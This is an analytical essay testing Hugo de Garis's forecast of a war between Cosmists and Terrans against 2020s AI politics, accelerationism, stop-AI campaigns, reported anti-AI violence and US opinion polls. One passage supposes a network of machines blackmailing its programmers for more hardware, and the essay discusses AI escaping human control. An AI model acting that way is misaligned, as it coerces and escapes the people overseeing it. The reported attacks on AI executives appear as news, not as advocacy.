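# Hugo de Garis's forecast of a Cosmist–Terran split, compared with AI politics in the 2020s

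## What de Garis predicted and how it can be checked

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, is a retired AI researcher who forecast that humanity would go to war over whether to build machines far more intelligent than itself. He named such a machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect". He called people who want artilects Cosmists and people who want nobody ever to build them Terrans. He expected the war to come late in the 21st century and kill billions of people. Before the war, he expected several decades of political dispute that would move from universities to parliaments and then to sabotage. The predicted date of the war is still decades away, but AI has advanced enough since 2020 that the political part of the forecast can be compared with events.

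De Garis warned about far more advanced versions of the artificial brains he spent his career trying to build. He worked at a research institute in Japan from 1993 to 2000, later at Utah State University and finally at Chinese universities, until he retired in 2010. He used genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection in software, to evolve networks of artificial neurons instead of designing them by hand.

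### The texts, 1989 to 2008

De Garis (1989) first published the forecast in *AI Magazine*, in an article titled *What If AI Succeeds?* He predicted that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as a brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. He thought world politics would then probably center on which species should be dominant, and he asked for a world conference on the matter. In May 1989, in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay for a philosophy journal, de Garis (1990) named the two opposing camps Cosmists and "Terras" and compared them with the capitalists and communists of the 20th century. He already doubted that a ban would hold, because each military power would fear that the other side was building smarter soldier robots.

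De Garis (2001) gave his fullest account in a draft of his book *The Artilect War*, which describes step by step how the quarrel might turn into a war. The book came out in 2005. In a 2008 conference paper with the same title, he condensed the argument and gave more prominence to a possible third camp, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves by adding artificial parts to their brains.

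### The camps and their arguments

An artilect, in these texts, is a "godlike" machine with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. De Garis derives this number in the 2008 paper. He assumes the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal at up to 10 bits per second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits per second. A handheld device that stored one bit on every atom, and switched each atom in a quadrillionth of a second, would process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second. That is 10²⁴ times the brain's rate, and the factor would be 10³⁶ for a device the size of an asteroid. He concedes that speed is not intelligence, since the best supercomputers of 2008 came close to the brain's rate and were still "far from being intelligent by human standards". The nearest term in use today, superintelligence, means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks,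 which is a much lower threshold. The difference matters little for the politics, because the fear behind the Terran case applies to any machine that humans could not overpower.

De Garis defines a Cosmist as someone who favors building artilects and therefore accepts the risk that they will exterminate humanity. A person who wants AI to advance quickly because he thinks it is harmless is not a Cosmist in the full sense.

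The best Cosmist argument is a story in the 2001 draft. A visitor with godlike powers comes to Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into multicellular life, which means there will be no plants, no Einstein and no Beethoven. The rise of larger creatures harmed many bacteria, yet few people would wish it undone. De Garis thinks humans are in the same position as those bacteria, and that stopping evolution at the human level would be a "cosmic tragedy". The argument depends on artilects having lives or achievements of greater worth than ours, and he admits that humans are unable to recognize what those would be. He also lists economic and military momentum on the Cosmist side, which is a reason to expect that people will build artilects but doesn't show that they should.

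The Terran argument is about risk. An artilect might regard people as people regard mosquitoes, which they swat without a thought for how intricate they are. De Garis thought his own method of evolving circuits increased the risk. Engineers who mutate a circuit, test it and keep the best versions can get it to work without understanding it, so they cannot tell from its structure what it will do next. Terrans would also resent Cosmists for risking other people's lives. Moving the experiments to a distant planet would not help, because the artilects could come back.

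De Garis thought compromise was impossible because humanity either builds artilects or does not. Building them carries some risk of extinction, and the risk is zero only if nobody ever builds them, so a Terran who insists on zero risk cannot accept a compromise that leaves any. He went on to argue that Terrans would feel justified in killing "a few hundred or a few million Cosmists" to protect billions. It is not obvious that a count of lives would justify this. With six billion people on Earth, roughly the population in 2001, killing three million would save more lives than it took only if it removed a chance of extinction greater than one in two thousand, a calculation that a Terran who demands zero risk never makes.

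The forecast's weak point is its assumption that nobody can control the risk. Anyone who thinks testing and controls can make the risk tolerable can take another position and support building under conditions. De Garis considered this. His Cosmists propose testing early artilects in the factory, and his Terrans reply that a machine as intelligent as a human could do its damage during the test. But he assumed the public would find the reply convincing, and much of the forecast depends on this assumption.

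De Garis also dismissed the idea that humans could avoid the conflict by becoming cyborgs. He thought this would work only if all of humanity changed into artilects at the same speed, so that nobody was left to fight over the question. He estimated that a piece of future computing matter the size of a grain of sugar would have trillions of times the capacity of the brain it was put into. Terrans would see such a cyborg as an artilect in disguise, and hate it all the more because they could not tell it from a human at a distance.

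De Garis took both sides himself, writing in 2001 "So publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist." For about ten years he had presented both cases without choosing, until friends called him a hypocrite. He then chose the Cosmists and continued his research, which he thought it was premature to stop, but wrote the book so that humanity could still stop people like him if it wanted to. *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of a 90-minute interview that the foundation put online in June 2026, describes him as still torn. Current AI systems impress him so much that he treats them almost as intellectual companions, and he doubts that humans can guarantee long-term control over machines that keep improving themselves. The summary gives no new date for the war.

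### From debate to war

De Garis tied the order of events to the progress of the machines, writing that "the real timing of the war will depend upon the neuro-engineers". He expected chips to shrink until, around 2020, one atom could hold one bit. Nanotechnology, the construction of devices atom by atom, would mature between 2020 and 2030 and give neuroscientists molecule-sized robots for exploring the brain. Engineers would copy each discovery into their machines and evolve whatever was too complex to design. He expected an artificial brain industry to be established by 2010 and thriving by 2020.

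De Garis expected this to be slow. He thought a "singularity", in which machines improve themselves so fast that they escape human control, was unlikely for about fifty years. He recognized that his whole political forecast depended on that judgment. If the singularity came early and suddenly, the debate would be irrelevant because humans would no longer be making the decisions.

Developers built the AI of the 2020s differently from how de Garis predicted, by training large neural networks on enormous quantities of text, without molecular robots and with little help from brain science. This undermines his engineering forecast more than his political one. In his account, the public is moved by using machines that get noticeably smarter every few years, and people can have that experience however the machines work.

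The forecast in the 2001 draft starts with a debate among intellectuals, which de Garis expected between 2000 and 2010 and hoped the book would set off. Journalists join in. If the machines fail to improve, the debate goes quiet and the public grows tired of warnings. Later, machines that can hold conversations enter people's homes. At first they talk like small children and people laugh at them, but after several better models the owners start to ask how smart the makers will let them get. Priests preach about the question and speakers raise it at local political meetings. National politicians, who had thought it science fiction, take it up once it is popular. Little happens at this stage, because the machines are useful and have hurt nobody.

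In de Garis's forecast, governments set up advisory boards as machines come close to human performance, and the boards repeat in more careful language what the early visionaries wrote. In the 2008 version, Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg political parties form at about this point. Terran groups begin to sabotage companies, researchers get bodyguards, and assassins target the heads of firms. Even so, de Garis expected most people to keep grudgingly accepting smarter machines.

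In the draft, an accident or an attack by a machine changes their minds. De Garis would not predict which, but he mentions a household robot that poisons its owners, soldier robots out of control, a stock market shock that throws millions out of work, and a network of machines that blackmails its programmers for more hardware. The worse the incident, the stronger the demand for a ban, and the United Nations would probably try to forbid machines above some safe level of intelligence. A ban might take a series of incidents, because so much of the economy would depend on the industry. Some countries would hold out. He suggests that Japan could hardly obey a ban that Korea or China ignored. Further incidents would persuade the remaining countries, until probably every country had an official Terran policy.

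By then, committed Cosmists would have gone underground or moved to places with lax policing. If a person could build an artilect in a basement, even democracies would have to spy on their citizens to enforce the ban. De Garis calls the rest of his story speculation. A few hundred Cosmists settle on an asteroid, perhaps posing as miners or as a religious order, and develop artilects and weapons in secret. The Terrans find out, each side threatens the other, and the war begins. The 2008 paper includes neither the incident nor the ban. In that version, the Terrans fear they will soon be too weak to resist, so they seize the world government that de Garis thought likely by mid-century and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists have expected this and strike back.

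### Five claims to check

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, describes de Garis's book as a religious apocalypse, and much of the text supports this reading. De Garis calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion" and artilects gods, and he suggests that an earlier artilect may have created our universe. He expects a new age after the war and sees "a kind of cosmic inevitability" in it, because if the Terrans win, a later generation of Cosmists will try again until they succeed. No evidence could refute that ending, since a Terran victory would only count as a delay. But the earlier stages can be checked whether or not de Garis's thinking was religious, because parties, advisory boards, sabotage and bans leave records.

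Those stages reduce to five claims.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The question of building artilects comes to lead politics | Voters rank it among their main concerns and elections turn on it | People have opinions on it but vote on other issues |
| Two camps form around that question | Rival movements that disagree about whether to build superintelligence at all | The main disputes concern something else, or most of those involved want to build under conditions |
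| The public divides over it | Opinion gathers at two opposed poles and the sides grow hostile | Broad agreement, or widespread ambivalence |
| The dispute becomes organized, then violent | Parties and pressure groups, followed by repeated sabotage and attacks on AI firms | Organized groups that keep to lobbying, lawsuits and elections for years |
| An incident brings a ban | A harmful act by a machine, then a legal ceiling on machine intelligence that some countries resist | Serious incidents that lead only to reporting rules or safety tests |

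The claim about politics depends on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. The issue has to be which species should be dominant, so campaigns over jobs lost to AI or the electricity that data centers use do not count, although they are part of AI politics. Because de Garis gave the question the whole century to become the top issue, a low ranking in the 2020s would be only weak evidence against him.

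The obvious candidates for the two camps are effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and the groups that campaign to pause or ban the most capable systems. Whether they fit depends on why they disagree, because de Garis described a disagreement about values between people who see the same danger. An accelerationist who denies that AI could exterminate humanity disagrees with the Terrans about a fact, which new evidence could in principle settle.

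De Garis's forecast of how the public would divide is harder to judge, partly because he expected two different things. In the opening chapter of the draft, he infers from votes at his lectures that people split about evenly. In the sixth chapter, he expects fear to bring the majority over to the Terrans. The two are compatible if calm audiences split evenly and a frightened public later sides mostly with the Terrans, but a single survey result cannot match both. An even split also differs from polarization, in which opinion gathers at two opposed poles, often with growing hostility between the sides. A population is divided but not polarized if half lean slightly one way and half slightly the other, and it is neither divided in this way nor polarized if four in five people firmly agree. De Garis noticed that most of his listeners were, like him, drawn to both sides.

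A single act of violence is weak evidence for or against the forecast. De Garis expected the first attacks to come from a fringe, so one arson attack would fit his forecast, but it would also fit a world in which angry individuals sometimes attack companies in the news. The pattern over several years is better evidence, as is whether organized groups support or disown the attackers. The timing of a ban matters too, because if a government capped machine intelligence before any disaster, de Garis would be right about the policy but wrong that it takes a disaster to bring it about.

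None of this tests his prediction of the war itself, which he placed late in the century. He got his figure of billions of deaths by extending a line through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million), and three points are a poor basis for a forecast. He also wrote that the conflict could come about in many ways and that the details did not much matter to him. If the early stages fail to appear, he could still say that the war will come about some other way, but he would then have to explain how people who never formed hostile camps ended up at war.

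## What accelerationists and stop-AI activists say and do

Since 2022, effective accelerationists (e/acc) and the campaigners who oppose them, such as PauseAI and Stop AI, have argued over AI roughly as de Garis expected. But most accelerationists deny the danger de Garis's Cosmists accept, and most of their opponents would allow superintelligence if someone could show it was safe.

### Accelerationists and successionists

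Effective accelerationism began on Twitter. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, dates it to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In an online discussion transcribed on diyhpl.us as *Twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that he and a few others, including the pseudonymous Bayeslord, had bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and many of them work on preventing an AI catastrophe.

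In July 2022 Verdon and Bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which argues from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and turn it into entropy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive ways of doing this better. They conclude that people should help the process along, following "the will of the universe", and that regulators who try to steer it will fail. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, objects in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that the physics is speculative. Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that people ought to help the universe do what it tends to do.

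A Cosmist could have written much of this. Verdon and Bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life, and Verdon counts himself among the post-humanists, who expect intelligence to leave biology behind to reach the stars. They also argue that humans would not exist if every ancestral species had been scared of evolving into something else. De Garis makes the same argument with his story of the bacteria.

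They do not share the Cosmist's fear, though. Torres's Truthdig essay quotes Verdon as giving an AI catastrophe a "zero or near zero probability". The *Notes* dismiss the related worry that unconscious machines might take over, claiming that conscious ones would outcompete them. That argument does not address the risk of a conscious machine that kills people. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Verdon by saying that Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worse, but that does not settle whether the consciousness has to be human. Whether Verdon is a Cosmist depends on what he would do if he came to believe the risk was large, and his founding text leaves that open.

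Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and the movement's best-known ally, is not a Cosmist. He wrote in June 2023 that "AI will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it." His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, lists Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among its "patron saints" and argues that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented. He wants AI because he thinks it will save human lives, so he would have no reason to want it if it were going to end them all. Other accelerationists accept that a dangerous AI is possible but, according to Torres, trust the free market to produce a thousand good ones to fight it.

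Successionists, who think it acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, fit de Garis's definition better. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, argued in a 2023 talk titled "AI Succession" that the handover is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella organizes symposia about a "worthy successor", an AI so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He told WIRED that his event was "very much focused on posthuman transition". Faggella does require the successor to be worthy, but that condition doesn't require humans to survive.

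There are Chinese examples too. Joe Allen's essay on de Garis's prophecy, *Countdown to Gigadeath*, quotes Huang Tiejun, the dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence: "Our human race is only at one stage. Why stop?" Huang thought machine superintelligence would come sooner or later and saw no reason to wait. He added that humans need it to solve problems that are too hard for them. Andreessen could accept that argument, so the quotation does not prove that Huang would sacrifice humanity to build superintelligence.

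Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three views of human extinction. On "equivalence" views, extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about. On "further-loss" views, it is also bad because of everything that would never happen afterwards. On "pro-extinctionist" views, it would be better if humanity no longer existed. De Garis's Cosmist does not have to be a pro-extinctionist, since he can regard the death of humanity as a terrible loss and still think that artilects are worth the risk.

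Few people openly hold such views. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told another of Faggella's symposia that he wanted AI to stay a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. The small number of Cosmists counts against de Garis's expectation that they would be one of two great political camps, because the accelerationists with money and a following mostly promise that AI will be good for humans. It does not refute the last part of his story, which needed only a few hundred Cosmists.

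### What the opponents demand

The stop-AI movement has published more precise demands. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, released an open letter that more than 30,000 people signed. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI the same spring to lobby and hold protests. Stop AI, which began in the San Francisco area in 2024, prefers civil disobedience, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had worked on AI safety theory for years, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* that October, and its signers ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

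| Group or document | Demand | When development could resume | Terran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model | After the pause, under shared safety rules | No |
| PauseAI | A pause in training the most powerful general-purpose systems | When people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control | No |
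| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | After "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in" | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | An international halt, because anything like today's methods would kill everyone | When humans understand far better what they are building | No, though the halt could last for decades |
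| Stop AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Never | Yes |

Only Stop AI demands that machines smarter than humans never be built. Its organizers have argued that nobody could prove such a machine would stay safe, which is close to the Terran insistence on zero risk. The other groups want to wait until it is safe to build one, which leaves room for the bargaining de Garis thought impossible, because the two sides can negotiate over what evidence of safety would be enough.

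The distinction may matter less in the short run. Nobody knows how to meet the conditions in the 2025 statement, and until somebody does, its signers and a strict Terran could vote for the same law. The coalition de Garis predicted could therefore form even though most of its members do not hold the view he attributed to them. It would be less stable than he predicted, because a convincing demonstration of safety would split it.

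Unlike a Terran, Allen would keep most of his objections even if artilects were proved impossible. He calls de Garis's future the "most gruesome" of those that transhumanists have projected, but also the "most honest", because de Garis admits the harm that building gods might do. Allen describes himself as "more agnostic" than the true believers about whether AI will ever become superhuman. He is sure only that phones, mass surveillance and drones have already damaged human culture, and he expects AI to do at least as much harm.

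### What the two-camp picture misses

De Garis imagined two camps that see the same danger but want different futures. Torres argues that accelerationists and effective altruists in Silicon Valley have "more or less identical" visions of the future and disagree mainly about how likely AI is to kill everyone and whether governments should intervene. Both movements want civilization to spread through space and keep growing. Verdon calls stagnation more dangerous than growth, and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, also worries about stagnation in his book. His co-founder Toby Ord has written that keeping humanity forever as it is might squander most of its potential.

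Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group these movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for seven overlapping beliefs. These include transhumanism, which favors using technology to enhance human bodies and minds, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan replies that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of the people in it. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and equal laws, but that doesn't mean the parties want the same thing. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay kills people.

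For the purpose of testing de Garis's forecast, Brennan is right that people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up are political opponents, however similar their hopes for the distant future. But Torres's quotations weaken de Garis's explanation of the conflict. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that minds descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. If Yudkowsky shares that hope, he opposes superintelligence now because he expects it to go wrong. De Garis had no name for someone who wants a posthuman future but would ban the machines that might bring it about.

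Many of the people who warn that AI could cause extinction are also building it. Allen notes that some of the loudest warnings come from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as from de Garis. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Musk signed the March letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, within months. De Garis had the same divided loyalty, but these executives generally say that they can make the risk manageable. His scheme has no place for their position, which is that AI should be built under certain conditions.

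Critics of AI's present harms fit neither camp. They study worker exploitation, biased algorithms, disinformation and environmental damage, and many regard talk of extinction as a distraction from these problems. Torres puts these critics about three feet from both movements on the map. Torres shares their concerns but, according to Brennan, supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. Torres has also called on humanity to "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Torres's position is closer to the Terran "never" than anything in the March 2023 letter.

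De Garis's Cyborgs most resemble transhumanists, but in this dispute transhumanists are on both sides rather than in a separate camp. Verdon and Bayeslord reject the idea that transhumanism is the only moral path, because they find it too attached to the human form.

One part of the argument does resemble de Garis's account of how Terrans would justify killing. Torres criticizes Yudkowsky for supporting a hypothetical treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI, even nuclear powers. Brennan answers that governments have weighed such risks since 1945 and that Torres's own moratorium would be hard to enforce without a threat of force. Strikes under such a treaty differ greatly from a Terran group's attack on a laboratory, because states would act under a public agreement after warning the offender. But anyone who thinks a single laboratory could kill everyone must decide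 how to respond to a government that refuses to stop, and de Garis saw early that the response might be war.

### Attacks and how the movements responded

By September 2025, there was little sign of the sabotage and assassinations that de Garis forecast. *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI*, an analysis published that month by the risk intelligence company RANE, described "only sporadic violent plots and a few low-level attacks" on data centers and similar targets, but forecast that AI would feed existing kinds of extremism and create new ones.

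The most serious case came seven months later. Federal prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of traveling to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home on April 10, 2026. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for the killing of AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him.

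He had not been convicted as of a hearing in July. He pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026), and he also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. His lawyer told reporters in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

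The Justice Department's summary describes a document against AI but does not mention extinction. The evidence that fear of extinction motivated him comes from The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a briefing by a security research group. It traces his online activity from an interest in AI safety to the belief that AI threatens human existence, and finally to an endorsement of martyrdom. If this account and the charges are accurate, he justified killing much as de Garis thought Terrans would. The claim of psychosis makes the case weaker evidence for de Garis's forecast, because he predicted that large numbers of ordinary people would reason this way.

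The accused had a slight connection to PauseAI, an organized group. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to PauseAI, he had no role in the group but had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there, none with an explicit call to violence and one that the group called "ambiguous". The Soufan Center describes him as posting "regularly", which seems an overstatement for 34 messages in two years. It also found that PauseAI and many other organizations critical of AI had distanced themselves from the attack and from violence in general. Some people online praised the attacker, though far fewer than had praised the killing of the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024.

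In November 2025, Stop AI announced that it had expelled one of its founders after he assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police that he might be a danger to AI company employees. De Garis expected organized Terran groups to carry out sabotage, but Stop AI, the group whose demand comes closest to his definition of a Terran, reported one of its own members to the police.

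Other attacks had different motives. On April 6, four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center in his city, and left a note that read "no data centers". People in San Francisco have put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis to stop them, and others have vandalized the cars. The Soufan Center's survey of hostile posts found that most were about jobs, electricity prices, the environment and the concentration of wealth. These grievances can lead to violence, but they are not about which species should be dominant.

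The victims may also differ from those in de Garis's forecast, where the targets are the people who create the machines. The Soufan Center cites the terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who argues that as executives hire more guards, attackers may turn to local officials, who approve AI projects in their towns and are easier to reach.

Executives have hired more guards, as de Garis predicted. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* reports that SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, disclosed paying his private security firm $4 million in a year. That was double the figure from two years before. Musk has made enemies for many reasons besides AI, so the increase is weak evidence that anyone fears Terrans in particular. AlterNet also reports that major AI firms are hiring counterterrorism experts, which is more direct evidence.

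Police and companies have begun to watch opponents of AI. Internal documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence centers warn of "anti-tech extremism", according to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026). *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September that the company was building its own system. De Garis also expected democracies to spy on their citizens, but he thought they would do it to catch Cosmists breaking a ban, whereas the people being watched in 2026 are calling for one. Researchers quoted by AlterNet warn that monitoring peaceful protesters could backfire.

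Accelerationist rhetoric may contribute to the danger. Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Verdon's appeal to the "will of the universe" and Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable are examples of such talk. Someone who believes these claims and fears AI has little reason to trust in lobbying.

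De Garis described a campaign of repeated attacks, and one alleged attempt on an executive's life does not yet amount to that. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examines whether such a campaign could develop by comparing the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how terrorist causes emerge. In the incidents described here, the targets were people and companies that build or support AI, and none of the attackers was an accelerationist. This matches the order de Garis predicted, in which Cosmists fight back only after Terrans start killing them. Peaceful accelerationists in the 2020s are therefore consistent with his forecast, but they would be just as peaceful if no war were coming.

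## What opinion surveys show

De Garis based his belief in an even split on votes at his own lectures. At the end of a talk, he asked the audience whether "humanity should build artilects" despite the risk that the machines might one day decide to wipe humanity out, and he allowed only a yes or a no. He had expected about 10% Cosmists and 90% Terrans, but he reported results that were usually around 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60.

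That range is about what chance would produce if de Garis had drawn audiences of 100 at random from an evenly divided population. But people who go to a lecture on godlike machines are probably more curious about them than most people are. They also voted just after hearing a speaker who privately wanted artilects built. De Garis published no counts, dates or audience sizes, so nobody can check how typical a 60/40 result was.

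Another self-selected group gave a very different result. For Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 1,787 readers answered a poll on whether AI should be allowed to reach the point where it improves itself and escapes human control. Of these, 46% wanted to stop AI development now, 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards existed, and only 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Like de Garis's listeners, these readers are not a representative sample, but they had more than two answers to choose from.

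De Garis also expected most people to side with the Terrans once the machines came close and frightened them. Representative surveys are a better test of both expectations, though nearly all the useful ones are American.

### Counting Terrans and Cosmists

The survey closest to de Garis's question is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes online interviews with 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that its proponents expect enormous benefits, and that its critics warn of extreme risks.

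Thirty percent of respondents said nobody should ever develop superintelligence. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Sixteen percent accepted development through normal business processes or faster, including 5% who chose "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as ambiguous.

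How Terran this public is depends on whether one counts the 34% who set a condition, which a strict Terran would not accept. The table gives the ratio of opponents to supporters with and without those people counted as Terrans, then repeats the calculation with a broader definition of a supporter.

| Opponents | Supporters | Ratio | Split, Terran/Cosmist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, or not until safe (64%) | As quickly as possible (5%) | 12.8 to 1 | 93/7 |
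| Never (30%) | As quickly as possible (5%) | 6 to 1 | 86/14 |
| Never, or not until safe (64%) | Normal business processes or faster (16%) | 4 to 1 | 80/20 |
| Never (30%) | Normal business processes or faster (16%) | 1.9 to 1 | 65/35 |
| De Garis's original expectation | | 9 to 1 | 90/10 |
| De Garis's typical vote | | 1 to 1 | 50/50 |

With the narrow definition of a supporter, the two ratios fall on either side of the 90/10 split that de Garis first expected and later abandoned. Only the last calculation comes near his lecture results, and it leaves out more than half the sample. Even the supporters may not be Cosmists, because the survey had no question about whether they would accept a risk of human extinction.

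De Garis's yes-or-no vote would have forced the people in the middle to choose. Those who want proof of safety first should logically vote no, because his question assumes the risk exists. For the surveyed public to split 50/50, everyone who accepts normal development would have to vote yes, along with nearly two-thirds of the conditional and ambiguous groups. That could happen after a persuasive lecture, but the survey provides no evidence that it would.

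The result partly fits his prediction of a Terran majority. Most respondents opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, and about half (49%) expected it within five years, so the choice was not remote to them. They had reached that view without the machine-caused disaster he thought would be needed. But unlike de Garis's Terrans, the largest single group would change its mind if someone proved the technology safe.

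The Future of Life Institute published the poll alongside its *Statement on Superintelligence*, so it had an interest in the result. Transformer discloses that the institute donates to its publisher. Later polls still point the same way. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that level of support for a bill combining a pause with a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams leans toward the bill's sponsors. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

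These findings conflict less than they seem to, because many people will support any proposal that sounds cautious. In the 2025 survey, 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. So at least 37% supported both, even though a pause would stop development rather than slow it. In the same survey, 67% thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to. At least 33% accepted both reasons, much like the torn listeners de Garis described.

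### Whether opinion is splitting

If Americans were polarizing over AI, the enthusiastic and fearful groups should both grow, but in Pew Research Center's surveys only the concerned group has. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the longest series on this question, most recently from 3,488 adults in June 2026. The share who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who feel more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026, when another 37% were equally concerned and excited.

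Opinion on the speed of AI development is similarly lopsided. In late September, a poll of 2,140 adults by the research center AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, as summarized in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported shares of 63% and 2% in February. Earlier, the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey series on attitudes to AI had found that 49% thought the pace was too fast. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, written after the open letters of 2023, describes this as a sign of serious public concern. The questions differ too much to measure the change exactly.

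Young adults were once the most likely to join a camp enthusiastic about AI. In Pew's surveys, a quarter of those under 30 were more excited than concerned about AI in 2021, but only 11% were in 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of young adults believed AI does more harm than good, up from 30% in 2023.

Party politics could still produce a split. In 2023, Republicans were the more worried party. Mahoning Matters reports that 59% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, and Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts the gap with Democrats at about 15 points. By June 2025 the parties were almost level, at 50% and 51%. Democrats then became the more worried party on other questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

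Concern about human extinction shows the same reversal. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. This shift is the clearest sign in these surveys that the issue could divide Americans along political lines.

So far, liberals have become more afraid of AI, while conservatives' level of fear has not changed. De Garis's forecast requires some people to become more supportive of AI as others become more opposed, and neither party contains many people who are becoming more supportive. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% of Democrats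 and 9% of Republicans thought it had done too much.

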